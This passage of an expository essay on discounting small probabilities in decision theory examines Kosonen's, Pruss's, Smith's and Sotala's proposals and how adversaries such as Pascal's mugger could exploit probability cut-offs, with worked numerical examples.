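Kosonen suggests treating outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. This prevents arbitrary splitting when every version of a disaster is equally bad. But a city's destruction next year is slightly better than its destruction tomorrow, since people get to live there for another year. If every date has its own utility, the disaster can still be split by date. The suggestion also does not help with Pruss's lottery, because every number pays a different amount.

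Even when the outcomes are clear, the agent can choose an option that is worse whatever happens. If she is offered a ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars, she values it the same as no ticket. One can fix this by letting her consider the ignored outcomes when two options are otherwise tied, but Kosonen gives a case where that is not enough. To keep the arithmetic simple, the cut-off is 3%:

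| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B pays at least as much as option A in every column, and 90 dollars more in the second. The agent ignores the 100-dollar prize in both options, because its total probability is only 1% in A and 2% in B. This leaves a 50% chance of 10 dollars in A, which is worth 0.50/0.99 × 10 = 5.05 dollars after rescaling, and a 49% chance in B, which is worth 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5 dollars. The agent therefore picks A. It values B less because raising the prize in the second column from 10 to 100 dollars causes the agent to ignore that prize.

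### Dropping improbable states

The agent could ignore *states* instead of outcomes. States are the ways the world might turn out regardless of her choice. She compares the options state by state and leaves out every state whose probability is below the cut-off. In the table, this removes both middle columns. The two options then tie, and the tie-breaking rule favours B, as it should.

States raise the same question of description. Kosonen considers merging states whenever each of the options under comparison pays the same in all of them. This can make the agent's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, the agent ignores probabilities below 2%, and there are three tickets:

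- The double ticket pays $1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- The safe ticket always pays $10.
- The single ticket pays $1,000 on the number 1, and otherwise $1.

When the agent compares the double ticket with the safe one, the numbers 1 and 2 make up one state with a probability of 2%, which she counts. The double ticket is worth 20 dollars, so she prefers it. When she compares the safe ticket with the single one, the number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%, so she ignores it and prefers a sure 10 dollars to 1 dollar. When she compares the single ticket with the double one, she has to separate the numbers 1 and 2 because the single ticket pays differently on them. Each has a probability of 1%, so she ignores both and prefers 1 dollar to nothing.

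She therefore prefers double to safe, safe to single, and single to double. Whichever of the three tickets she picks, she would prefer one of the others.

She could divide up the states once, by looking at all the tickets together. Then she ignores the numbers 1 and 2 and takes the safe ticket. But if the single ticket is not on offer, she takes the double ticket, so adding a ticket she doesn't want changes her choice between the other two. She could instead compare each option separately with doing nothing, but then she would again choose A over B in the earlier table.

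Ignoring a state has other drawbacks. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent who ignores a state no longer cares whether its outcome is bad or much worse. The agent also refuses every bet on that state, even at odds that anyone else would find generous.

### Cutting off the tails

In a better version, the agent lists an option's outcomes from worst to best, removes a probability equal to the cut-off from each end, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The agent still considers an improbable outcome if it falls in the middle of the list.

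Pruss proposes something similar. For a cut-off of $\epsilon$, he finds the lowest value that the utility has at most an $\epsilon/2$ chance of exceeding, and lowers any higher utility to that value. He raises the lowest utilities by the same rule. In his lottery with $N$ = 1,000,000 and a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, this changes only the 50 highest and 50 lowest prizes. The changes cancel out, so the lottery is still worth almost 500,000 dollars.

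Trimming the tails also gives the right answer for options A and B. With 3% removed from each end, both are worth about $5.11, and the tie-breaking rule selects B. Kosonen finds that this version avoids the earlier dominance violations and circular preferences.

It doesn't always stop the mugger, though. Suppose Pascal thinks he has a 1% chance of an afterlife better than anything the mugger could promise, and his cut-off is 1 in 10,000. The thousand quadrillion happy days are not among the best 1 in 10,000 of his prospects, so he counts them even if the chance of getting them is one in a googol. He will therefore pay if the mugger promises enough, even though the afterlife would be better.

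One could instead trim the *changes* an option makes to what the agent would have had anyway. Pascal would then ignore the mugger again. But Kosonen notes that a rule of this kind must sometimes rank a gamble above one that is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some.

Because of lotteries like Pruss's, a discounter needs some procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of orthodox decision theory or makes the agent's preferences circular. Pascal's afterlife is an example of the first problem, and the three tickets are an example of the second. Cibinel argues that letting the cut-off vary with the context does not help, because one of the two problems always returns.

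Smith and Monton could accept some fanatical verdicts and say that their rule at least prevents others. But the rule would then lose its main attraction, which was that it seemed to deal with all such cases at once.

### Negligible risks that add up

Another objection, from Yoaav Isaacs's *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), is that Smith's proposal would allow an agent to take an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward over a series of choices, unless the agent gives up dominance reasoning.

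Suppose a button pays you a cent each time you press it and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing you. Under Buffon's cut-off, you ignore the risk and press, and the same reasoning applies to every later press. If you plan to press 100,000 times, you could make up to 1,000 dollars, but you have a 63% chance of dying before you finish. With 500,000 presses, the chance of dying is over 99%.

Smith and Monton reply that one should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The decision is then whether to press the button 100,000 times, which carries a 63% risk, too large to neglect. Pruss makes the same argument about benefits. Someone who lives forever and keeps refusing the same small chance of a gigantic benefit will almost surely miss out on infinite value. He therefore suggests trimming the tails of whole policies instead of single choices, so that a small chance counts if it comes up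 often enough.

This answer works well for the button but less well when the choices differ. Kosonen describes a series of gambles for an agent whose cut-off is just below 1%. She can risk 1 cent for a 1% chance of 10 dollars. If she wins, she can risk the 10 dollars for a 1% chance of 10,000, then the 10,000 for a 1% chance of 10 million, and so on. Each gamble's chance of winning is above her cut-off, so if she considers them one at a time, she accepts each one. Her chance of winning ten times in a row is 1 in $10^{20}$, and she will almost certainly lose money. If someone had offered her the whole series at once, she would have ignored such a small chance.

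Risks can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, so the shot looks good for every individual. Yet the bullet will probably hit somebody. In another, an asteroid is approaching, and each of many defence stations has a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

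The operators could ask what they can achieve together. But then what each operator should do depends on how many other stations exist, even if they are far away and she can't affect them. An operator with the only station should do nothing, while one with the same equipment and the same chance of success should fire if there are enough other stations.

### The Independence Money Pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free. Kosonen considers one money pump an especially serious problem for discounters, including those who trim the tails. It relies on a violation of Independence, the axiom that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y if the two gambles are otherwise the same.

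Suppose you trim 1% from each tail. You would much rather have nothing than take an even gamble between winning 1 dollar and losing a million. Now suppose you hold a package that gives you a 98% chance of getting 1 dollar and a 2% chance of having to take that gamble. The overall chance of losing a million is 1%, so you ignore it and value the package at 1 dollar.

A trader now approaches you with two offers:

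1. Before anyone knows whether you will have to take the gamble, you can pay half a cent. If you do, you keep the package and the trader leaves you alone.
2. If you don't pay, and it turns out that you have to take the gamble, the trader will let you exchange it for nothing, free of charge.

Looking ahead, you see that you will accept the second offer if it comes, because your chance of losing a million will then be 50%, which you can't ignore. Declining the first offer therefore gives you a 98% chance of 1 dollar and a 2% chance of nothing. After trimming, this is worth 0.97/0.98 dollars, or about 99 cents. If you pay the half cent, you have a package worth 99.5 cents, so you pay.

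But you could have had the same package for free by declining both offers. You have paid to lose an opportunity to escape the gamble. You would make the same choice if the possible loss were a billion dollars instead of a million.

According to Kosonen, you can't respond here by evaluating similar choices together. You might instead stop looking ahead and take each offer as it comes. Then you would decline to pay, and later exchange the gamble for nothing, which is fine. But the trader can reverse the scheme. You start with a 98% chance of 1 dollar and a 2% chance of nothing, and pay half a cent to exchange it for the package, which you value more. If you then have to take the gamble, you exchange it for nothing. You end up with what you started with, minus half a cent.

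Resolute planning looks more promising. You decide at the start to decline both offers, and you stick to the plan. This keeps the package and costs nothing. However, if you have to take the gamble, the plan requires you to accept a 50% chance of losing a million dollars when you could walk away. Kosonen can adjust the numbers to make the loss almost certain, and she concludes that no reasonable theory recommends accepting it.

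A resolute discounter can reply that a choice may be reasonable as part of the best plan even if it would be foolish on its own. Kosonen acknowledges that some will accuse her of begging the question, because calling the plan irrational may just amount to saying that the agent is irrational to value the package so highly. But that valuation is hard to defend, because the agent would rather keep a 1% risk of losing any amount, however large, than give up a 1% chance of a dollar.

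A cut-off of 1% is far too high, and the pump is much weaker with a realistic one. An agent will pay at most roughly the cut-off times the prize. With Monton's cut-off and a prize of a million dollars, that is less than a millionth of a cent, and the resolute agent would almost never have to carry out the unpleasant part of the plan. The pump is therefore better evidence that discounters have incoherent preferences than that they will lose much money. Kosonen also points out that agents who have unbounded utility and don't discount are vulnerable to money pumps of their own, so the argument gives no reason to return to maximising unbounded expected utility.

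### Deriving a cut-off from a lifetime of choices

The cut-offs so far were chosen mainly because they seemed small enough. Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to derive one from the justification for maximising expected utility. If you take a 10% chance of a dollar many times, you will average about 10 cents per attempt. The justification assumes that you can take enough bets for your average winnings to get close to the expected value.

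Some bets are so unlikely to pay off that you would almost certainly never win one, even if you kept taking them all your life. Suppose someone offers you a deal in which they promise to create $10^{100}$ happy lives, and you put the chance that they will deliver at 1 in $10^{21}$. If you accepted such a deal every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them paid off would be 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability if you would expect fewer than one payoff from all the deals of that kind you could make in your life.

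He gives an example with a lifetime of 1,000 units of time and three possible actions:

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per attempt | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | larger than a googolplex | about 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

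Ordinary expected utility favours B by an enormous margin. Under Sotala's rule the agent ignores B and repeats C.

This approach explains why a cut-off might differ from one agent to another, since someone who expects to live longer can accept longer odds. But Sotala concedes that requiring one expected payoff per lifetime is too strict. Most people will never be in a car crash that kills them, so the rule would imply that they shouldn't wear seat belts. He allows agents to require fewer expected payoffs if they are more averse to risk, but he has no principled way of deciding how many.

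Commenters on the post pointed out that the new rule still has the old problems. If an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases, you would ignore each disease considered separately, but not the chance of getting at least one of them. Under the rule, someone who lives 80 years should also ignore a terrible event that happens every 80.01 years, but devote their life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. One commenter considered phasing out small probabilities gradually, but realised that if the stakes are high enough, this only moves the abrupt cutoff, perhaps from once in 80 years to once in 8,000.

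The best defence in the thread is that small risks like car crashes add up over a lifetime, so a policy of heeding them will probably leave you better off, while a policy of paying muggers almost certainly won't. One could then choose the cut-off that gives the best *median* result, meaning the result you have an even chance of beating. This gives a reason for choosing a particular cut-off, but it assumes that the median is what matters, which a defender of expected utility would deny.

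### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* uses abnormality instead of probability as the test. An agent may ignore a state if it would be highly *abnormal*, meaning that it would call for much more explanation than its absence. In his example, you are choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. Taking that route slightly raises the chance that you will crash into an envoy's car, disrupt urgent negotiations and cause a nuclear war. If you include this in the calculation, it could outweigh the distance and the prices. Smith thinks you may leave it out, because a shopping trip that leads to nuclear war would need a great deal of explaining.

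The test seems to handle Pruss's lottery well. Every number is improbable, but none needs a special explanation, so the agent ignores none of them. Smith also avoids the problem with options A and B, because the agent ignores the same states for every option and uses ordinary expected utility to break ties. He also allows agents to maximise ordinary expected utility instead.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that agents should never ignore very severe risks, and give the example of building materials that release dangerous amounts of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith replies that whether a high radon level would be abnormal depends on the evidence. If an agent knows only that levels are low on average, a high level in one sample would need no special explanation, so the agent must consider that possibility. If the materials have passed thorough tests, the agent may be able to ignore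 it.

This dependence on evidence causes a problem when the agent expects to learn more. Kosonen shows this for a related rule, under which you ignore whatever you *know* won't happen. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for five correct numbers out of seven. Another ticket pays a fortune for all seven, but you know that it won't win, so you consider it worthless. You also learn that if you get five numbers right, someone will offer to swap your ticket for the other one. You would then need only two more correct numbers, so you would no longer know that the other ticket loses, and you would accept. You now regard that swap as giving up a winning ticket for a worthless one, so you pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep your ticket for free by refusing it.

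## Why does a cut-off fail against an adversary?

The problems so far arise even without an adversary, but some writers recommend small-probability discounting because of people like the mugger. Chalmers (2017) argues in *An offer you can't (rationally) refuse* that anyone can reorder an expected-utility maximiser's preferences by offering the right gambles, and that following Nicholas Smith's rule prevents this.

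Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, points out that the mugger's arithmetic works for any demand, because an adversary can always promise enough to outweigh what they demand. Razdan proposes that the agent discard any outcome whose probability is below a cut-off, including the one the adversary promises.

A cut-off works if the promise is improbable enough, but the adversary decides what to promise and how to make it believable. In a constructed example, an agent has linear utility, so a gain twice as large is worth twice as much to her. She ignores every probability below one in a billion ($10^{-9}$), and an adversary wants her to pay him 1 unit.

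### A story just above the cut-off

The adversary looks for a story whose probability she considers tiny but still above her cut-off. Suppose she gives one a probability of $10^{-8}$, and he promises her $10^9$ units if she pays him 1. The promise has an expected value of $10^{-8} \times 10^9 = 10$ units, so she pays. Trimming the tails of her prospects instead would hardly help. If she removed the best one-in-a-billion part, she would still count nine tenths of the chance he offers, which is worth about 9 units.

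If a unit is a dollar, the adversary doesn't need a story about magic. He can tell one about a billionaire who repays a small kindness with a fortune, which would be very strange but not impossible. He needs only one story with a probability above the cut-off, and he loses nothing if the agent turns down the others. The cut-off also limits how much he has to promise, because once a story's probability is above $10^{-9}$, a reward of a billion times what she gives up is enough to make her do anything.

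A cut-off would have kept Pascal from handing over his wallet in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". But Pascal had no cut-off, so the mugger had no reason to tell a more believable story.

### Evidence made to order

Suppose the adversary has only a wilder story, which she gives a probability of $10^{-10}$. She would ignore it, so he first shows her some evidence. He asks her to think of a number from 1 to 100 and then names it. He was certain to get it right if his story is true, but would have had a 1% chance if he was guessing. The likelihood ratio is 100, which raises the story's probability to about $10^{-8}$. His promise of $10^9$ units is again worth 10 to her.

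A more careful agent would suspect a conjuring trick. If she thinks one impostor in ten knows how to do it, she will expect an impostor to name the right number about 11% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only about 9, and the story's probability stays just below the cut-off. But she avoids paying only because she estimated well how often impostors can do such things, so an adversary with a better trick than she expects will still get her money.

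Razdan replies that the agent should set her cut-off at the probability that her own perception or reasoning has failed catastrophically, through faulty hardware, hallucination or deception. For a well-designed AI system, Razdan suggests, this might be $10^{-10}$ or less. If a story is less probable than such a failure, the failure will always be the better explanation of any evidence for the story, so no evidence can raise the story's probability above the cut-off.

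Evidence can favour a very improbable hypothesis over a breakdown of the senses if it is specific enough. Yudkowsky's coin-flipper is right to believe in the sequence she wrote down, even though a sequence of 34 flips has a prior probability below $10^{-10}$. A failure of her senses could have made her see a false sequence, but there is no reason why it should have been this one. An adversary will therefore look for evidence that is specific in this way.

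The reply has trouble even when a breakdown explains the evidence just as well. Suppose the agent gives a breakdown a probability of $10^{-9}$, sets her cut-off there, and gives the story $10^{-10}$. She then sees evidence that is 100 times more probable if either hypothesis is true than if neither is. This raises the probability of the breakdown to about $10^{-7}$ and that of the story to about $10^{-8}$. The story is still less probable than the breakdown, as Razdan says, but it is now above the cut-off. If she raised her cut-off to $10^{-7}$ to match, an adversary could make her ignore real dangers just by showing her enough strange things.

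### Harm in small doses

An adversary can also use the cut-off to hide a danger. Suppose a factory owner wants to get rid of a poisonous by-product, and a single exposure has a chance of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ of killing the agent. That is half her cut-off, so she ignores it. After a billion exposures, the chance that she has died is

$$1 - (1 - 5 \times 10^{-10})^{10^9} \approx 1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$$

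The factory owner could instead expose a billion people once each. If they all use her rule, none of them will object, and there is a 39% chance that at least one will die.

The factory owner deliberately creates the same problem that arises by accident with the previous section's button, which pays a cent and occasionally kills. He chooses the dose after learning which risks people will ignore, so if the cut-off were one in a trillion, he would use smaller doses and more of them.

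Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, explain why it is hard to fix this by choosing the cut-off more carefully. (A *de minimis* risk is one small enough to ignore.) They first argue that a sensible cut-off has to depend on how many people are at risk. If each person in a community of 100 faces a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death, there is about a 1% chance that anyone will die. In a world of $10^{20}$ people, a risk of 1 in a trillion each would kill about 100 million.

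Anyone using a cut-off then has to decide which group of people to apply it to. If each town applies it to itself, every town may find the risk negligible even though someone will almost certainly die. The factory owner would therefore prefer to go town by town. If a regulator applies the cut-off to everyone over all time, nobody can do the calculation. To assess a new chemical, the regulator would have to foresee its long-run effects, including those that depend on which other chemicals people introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a cut-off has no place in a theory of how to choose.

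### A penny for a catastrophe

The adversary can also offer the agent a penny, or 0.01 units, to sign a contract under which she will owe him a trillion units if a specified event happens. She thinks the event has a probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$, so her expected loss is 500 units. But she treats that probability as zero, so she counts only the penny and signs.

The adversary has bought insurance for far less than it is worth, without needing a story or staged evidence. He could offer her similar contracts on a billion independent events, and if she judged each contract separately, she would earn 10 million units and have a 39% chance of owing at least a trillion. The event may also be more probable than she thinks, because he chose it and may know something about it or be able to bring it about.

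Pruss (2023), in *Some problems with neglecting small probabilities*, gives an example in which the reward is improbable too. An agent is offered a 1.1-in-a-billion chance of a penny together with a 0.9-in-a-billion chance of a year of torture. Her cut-off lies between the two probabilities, so she counts the penny, ignores the torture and accepts. Yet the probabilities differ by only 0.2 in a billion, which is too little to matter by her own standard.

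Pruss then redescribes the offer she has just accepted as a 2-in-a-billion chance of facing a gamble with a 55% chance of a penny and a 45% chance of a year of torture. That gamble is obviously terrible, and she would refuse it if it were offered directly. An adversary can therefore get her to agree to a terrible deal by making the chance that it takes effect small enough.

Phasing out small probabilities gradually would not solve the whole problem. As long as the agent ignores some probabilities completely and gives higher ones at least some weight, Pruss can construct a deal that she would refuse, even though she would pay for a one-in-three chance of getting it. This leads to another of the money pumps from the previous section. Pruss is sympathetic to ignoring tiny probabilities and thinks it may be worth accepting this last result.

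### When someone else chooses the probabilities

A cut-off can work reasonably well for natural risks. Diseases and earthquakes did not change when Buffon decided to ignore chances below 1 in 10,000. An agent who ignores very improbable natural events will sometimes be unlucky, but she can expect most of them not to happen.

An adversary can influence the probability that a decision-maker compares with her cut-off. He decides which hypotheses she considers. She may never have thought of the generous billionaire until the adversary mentioned him, and the adversary is unlikely to mention another eccentric who rewards people for refusing such offers. He also decides how to divide a danger into separate risks and what evidence she sees. He can therefore make the probability fall on whichever side of the cut-off suits him.

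In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argues for the hypothesis that an AI system could be very good at achieving its goals and still have lasting weaknesses of this general kind. He defines an Achilles heel as a flaw that seldom or never causes mistakes in the situations a system normally meets, but leads to predictably bad choices in certain others.

One of his nine examples is a game in which a player starts with 2 dollars and can quit at any time or flip a coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by some number greater than 2. Tails ends the game and takes all the winnings, plus a further sum that grows with each flip. An agent who naively adds up what she might win by flipping forever gets an infinite expected value, so she never quits and is certain to lose. Casper's survey doesn't cover probability cut-offs, but they fit his definition well. An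 agent with a cut-off of one in a billion might make sensible decisions for years, but someone looking for the cut-off could then exploit it.

A cut-off doesn't help if the adversary's hypothesis is probable enough to pass it. This may be the case for hypotheses about worlds whose inhabitants try to influence the universal prior.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose the agent raises her cut-off from one in a billion to one in a million. She will now ignore the story whose probability is $10^{-8}$. The adversary with the $10^{-10}$ story would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 10,000, and tricks that produce such strong evidence are harder to find. So she is better protected against false promises.

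She is also easier to harm. She now ignores exposures a thousand times as dangerous as before, so the factory owner needs only a million of them to reach a 39% chance of killing her. She will also sign, for a penny, a contract that is a thousand times more likely to ruin her. Lowering the cut-off has the opposite effects, so no cut-off protects her against both kinds of adversary.

A higher cut-off also makes her ignore dangers that she should take seriously. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 1-in-2-million chance of hitting the Earth and killing all 8 billion people. That is 4,000 deaths in expectation, so better measurements of its orbit would be well worth paying for, but she would refuse to spend anything on them.

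Even a very low cut-off can rule out asteroid defence if each donor applies it to the difference her own money makes. Kosonen uses an estimate that spending 10,000 dollars on detecting asteroids lowers the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 33 quadrillion. That reduction is smaller than Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion.

More fundamentally, a mugging and a worthwhile long shot can have the same probability. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children promises to release it if you give her your pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer but accept the warlord's, even if the two had the same expected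 value. If they also have the same probability, no cut-off can separate them.

Kaczmarek suggests looking at what would have to be true for the reward to arrive. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our best understanding of the world, while the spell is possible only on theories we hardly believe. He calls outcomes like the spell's "outlandish" and would let agents ignore them. This limits the size of a mugger's promises, since one person can deliver only so much without magic. But he doesn't claim that it makes anyone immune to exploitation, because the warlord could be lying. The adversary who promises a billion dollars isn't relying on anything outlandish either.

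### Hiding the cut-off

An agent can't protect herself by keeping her cut-off secret, because the adversary can use trial and error to find a story that works. He starts with a wild story and a gigantic promise, then tells more and more plausible ones until she pays. This would be riskier for him if she reported failed muggers to the police, but then the punishment would deter him rather than the cut-off. The factory owner doesn't need to experiment. He can choose doses so small that any reasonable cut-off would exclude them, and use more of them.

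The agent could instead draw a new cut-off at random for each decision. Suppose the cut-off is $10^{-k}$, where $k$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 12. She will then consider the $10^{-8}$ story two times out of three. She will even consider a story with a probability of $10^{-11}$ one time in six, and a promise of $10^{12}$ units gives that story an expected value of 10 units. The adversary has to make more attempts, but loses nothing by making them.

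Randomising works somewhat better against the original doses. She would ignore a risk of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ only about 55% of the time. If she refused the exposure the rest of the time, a billion offers would give her a 24% chance of dying instead of 39%. However, she would be just as erratic about real dangers. She would take an asteroid with a 1-in-100-million chance of impact seriously on two days out of three and ignore it on the third, even though the risk had not changed.

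### Pooling related risks

Smith and Monton's advice to evaluate similar choices together is a much better answer to the factory owner. If the agent considers all billion exposures at once, she sees a 39% chance of death and refuses. But she has to recognise that they belong together, and the owner could make that harder by spreading them over many years or using several companies that each release a different chemical. Like the regulator, she would then need to know about everything else that might add to the risk.

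Pooling can also make her more cautious about real dangers. In Kosonen's asteroid case, it leads the operators to fire. Kosonen explains that the same reasoning wouldn't lead a crowd of victims to pay the mugger. The stations' chances add up because they are largely independent, whereas the victims' chances all depend on whether the mugger has magical powers. Even if a googolplex of people paid the same mugger, the chance that any of them would get the reward would still be tiny.

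An adversary can get round this by making the stories independent. Suppose twenty strangers approach the agent with unrelated stories, each with a probability of $10^{-10}$. She would ignore each story on its own, but if she pools them, the chance that at least one is true is about 2 in a billion, which is above her cut-off, so she counts them. If each stranger promises $10^{11}$ units in return for 1, every payment has an expected return of 10 units, and she pays all twenty. If someone instead offers her a single contract for a penny, there may be nothing to pool it with.

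The many-muggers argument that Hiller and Hasan defend handles divided risks without pooling them. Their mugger objects that you can split any danger into pieces too improbable to count. He might knock Pascal out in ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second, or in ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, each with a tiny probability. Hiller and Hasan answer that a small probability alone is no reason to ignore a possibility. You may leave out a remote possibility only if choosing otherwise would create an equally likely and equally good one. Moving away from the mugger lowers the risk at every instant, so nothing cancels that reduction, however finely he divides the time.

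This would protect the agent from the factory owner and let her pay for asteroid defence. It would protect her less from promises, because finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities balance exactly.

### Believing large promises less

The agent could also let her credence fall as the promise grows. The online post *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* discusses how an agent might tell an adversary from an honest opportunity, and one commenter suggests a prior that shrinks in proportion to the value of the bet. Suppose the agent gives a promise of $x$ units a probability of $0.1/x$. The promise then has an expected value of 0.1 units however large the adversary makes it, so she keeps her 1 unit without needing a cut-off.

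Twenty partners who each made the same promise would still get her to pay, because their promises would together be worth an expected 2 units. The silent colleagues in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue are a larger version of this trick. The adversary can also stage evidence. If he names the number she is thinking of and she accepts a likelihood ratio of 100, her credence in his promise rises to about $10/x$, and the promise is worth 10 units. The rule also doesn't protect her from the contract for a penny, where the adversary promises her very little.

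A credence that fell faster would be harder to exploit. If it were $0.1/x^2$, the same evidence would make a promise of a billion units worth only a hundred-millionth of a unit. But if she treated the asteroid the same way, with $x$ measured in lives, she would give a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people a prior probability of about $1.6 \times 10^{-21}$. The astronomers would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 320 trillion to convince her that the chance of an impact was even 1 in 2 million.

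That would be absurd, because the number of people on Earth has no effect on an asteroid's path. It makes more sense to be suspicious of a large promise, because the person who wants her money chose the number. To apply the rule only where it makes sense, she would have to know whether a large number comes from a measurement or from someone who profits if she believes it. Both can be true, since astronomers who ask for funding also have something to gain.

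## How much should a self-interested claim count as evidence?

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal asks the mugger why he should believe in his magic powers. The mugger admits that his word proves nothing, but insists that it must count a little in his favour. He also points to his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes, which he calls telltale signs of an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. Pascal replies that the mugger's conduct has not made him seem honest.

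The likelihood ratio of a statement depends on the speaker's motives. A passer-by who tells you that the station is on the left has nothing to gain by lying, so you can usually rely on the answer. The mugger, however, gains a wallet if Pascal believes him. A liar could easily make the same speech and wear the same black clothes, so neither is strong evidence that the mugger is telling the truth.

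### Evidence of power and evidence of a bargain

Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's claim is evidence against itself. Someone who can hand out quadrillions of happy days hardly needs 10 livres, so asking for a wallet in an alley is much more typical of an ordinary crook. Suppose one in a million strangers without powers would make Pascal this offer, but only one in a billion strangers with powers would. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 1,000, so hearing the offer lowers Pascal's credence that the mugger has powers from one in a quadrillion to one in a quintillion.

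This is a good reason to doubt the powers, but Pascal's decision depends on how much more likely he is to get the reward if he pays than if he refuses. The offer can increase this difference even while it makes the powers less likely. Suppose Pascal thinks that giving his wallet to a silent stranger with magic powers would raise his chance of a reward by one in a million. Before the mugger speaks, the powers have a probability of $10^{-15}$, so the difference is $10^{-15} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-21}$. Afterwards, the probability of the powers is only $10^{-18}$, but Bostrom's Pascal thinks that a mugger who had them would have about a 1-in-10 chance of keeping his word. The difference is now $10^{-18} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-19}$, so the offer has made paying a hundred times more attractive.

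The economist Robin Hanson made a suggestion about this connection in 2007, in response to Yudkowsky's original post. The online essay *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* quotes his remark. Others had proposed giving a low prior to states of the world in which many people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have a low correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. (This differs from his leverage argument, which lowers the prior itself.) If $N$ people are at stake, the number of lives the agent can expect to save by paying is

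$$N \times \big(P(\text{harm if she refuses}) - P(\text{harm if she pays})\big)$$

If claiming vast power had nothing to do with having it, the difference would be zero and no threat could make her pay. But a low correlation is not enough, because with a difference of $10^{-30}$ and a threat to $10^{35}$ people, she can still expect to save 100,000 lives by paying. Hanson's suggestion works against every threat only if the correlation weakens at least as fast as the number of people threatened grows.

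### Paying attracts liars

In a constructed example, strangers regularly offer an agent $10^6$ units of utility tomorrow if she gives up 1 unit today. One such offer in 100,000 is honest. Accepting therefore brings her $10^{-5} \times 10^6 = 10$ units on average, so she accepts.

Word gets around that she pays. The number of honest offers stays the same, but there are now a hundred times as many liars. Only about one claim in 10 million is now honest, and a payment of 1 unit returns 0.1 units on average, so she should stop paying. The same claim has become weaker evidence because her willingness to pay attracted more liars.

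One commenter on the online post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* warns that if you give this mugger 10 dollars, anyone can use the same argument to take 10 dollars from you as many times as they like. Another commenter imagines someone who owns all the money in the world and pays 10 dollars at a time for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the reward. This person would have about a 94% chance of running out of money before getting it. Those odds ought to worry most people, but they do not refute an expected-utility maximiser, who will accept them if the reward is large enough.

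In the constructed example, too, a mugger can promise more. When one claim in 10 million is honest, a promise of $10^8$ units is worth 10 again. Her payments may attract still more liars, but liars can weaken the evidence only so far. Suppose that at first one stranger in a million made these false claims. Once every stranger makes them, the number of liars has grown a millionfold and can't grow further. The honest share of claims has then fallen from $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-11}$, and a promise of $10^{12}$ units is still worth 10. The likelihood ratio can't fall below the chance that someone with real powers would make the claim, because additional liars can at most make it certain that a powerless stranger would make it.

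The agent is safe from promises of every size only if the probability that a promise is honest keeps falling as the promise grows. There is some reason to expect this, because a liar can promise any amount, while an honest person can promise only what she can deliver. If the agent pays only for promises of more than a billion units, all the liars will promise more than a billion, but few honest people will be able to.

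The blog post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* advises readers not to reward people for saying larger numbers, and to ask where a number comes from. You can care much more about a chance to save 20,000 birds than a chance to save 2,000 if you can check the mathematics behind the larger number, but you shouldn't if someone designing a pamphlet picked it. This is sensible advice about charity appeals, where the true number has some practical limit, but the mugger claims to have no such limit.

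### Does honesty fall fast enough?

Peter Baumann replies to Bostrom in *Counting on numbers* (2009). Like the warier Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he objects to stating the odds before hearing the promise. He finds it extremely implausible that the probability Pascal assigns doesn't depend on what the mugger promises.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects this solution because the mugger would use the same magic to supply any reward. If Pascal has already given the magic some probability, a bigger promise needn't be much less likely to be kept.

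A commenter defends Baumann with an example in which you put the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will deliver on any promise at 1 in $10^{30}$. If he then promises to do an easy card trick, the commenter argues, you should think it about 80% likely that he will do it. The post's author answers that the mugger would do the trick without magic, so the example doesn't apply to promises that need magic.

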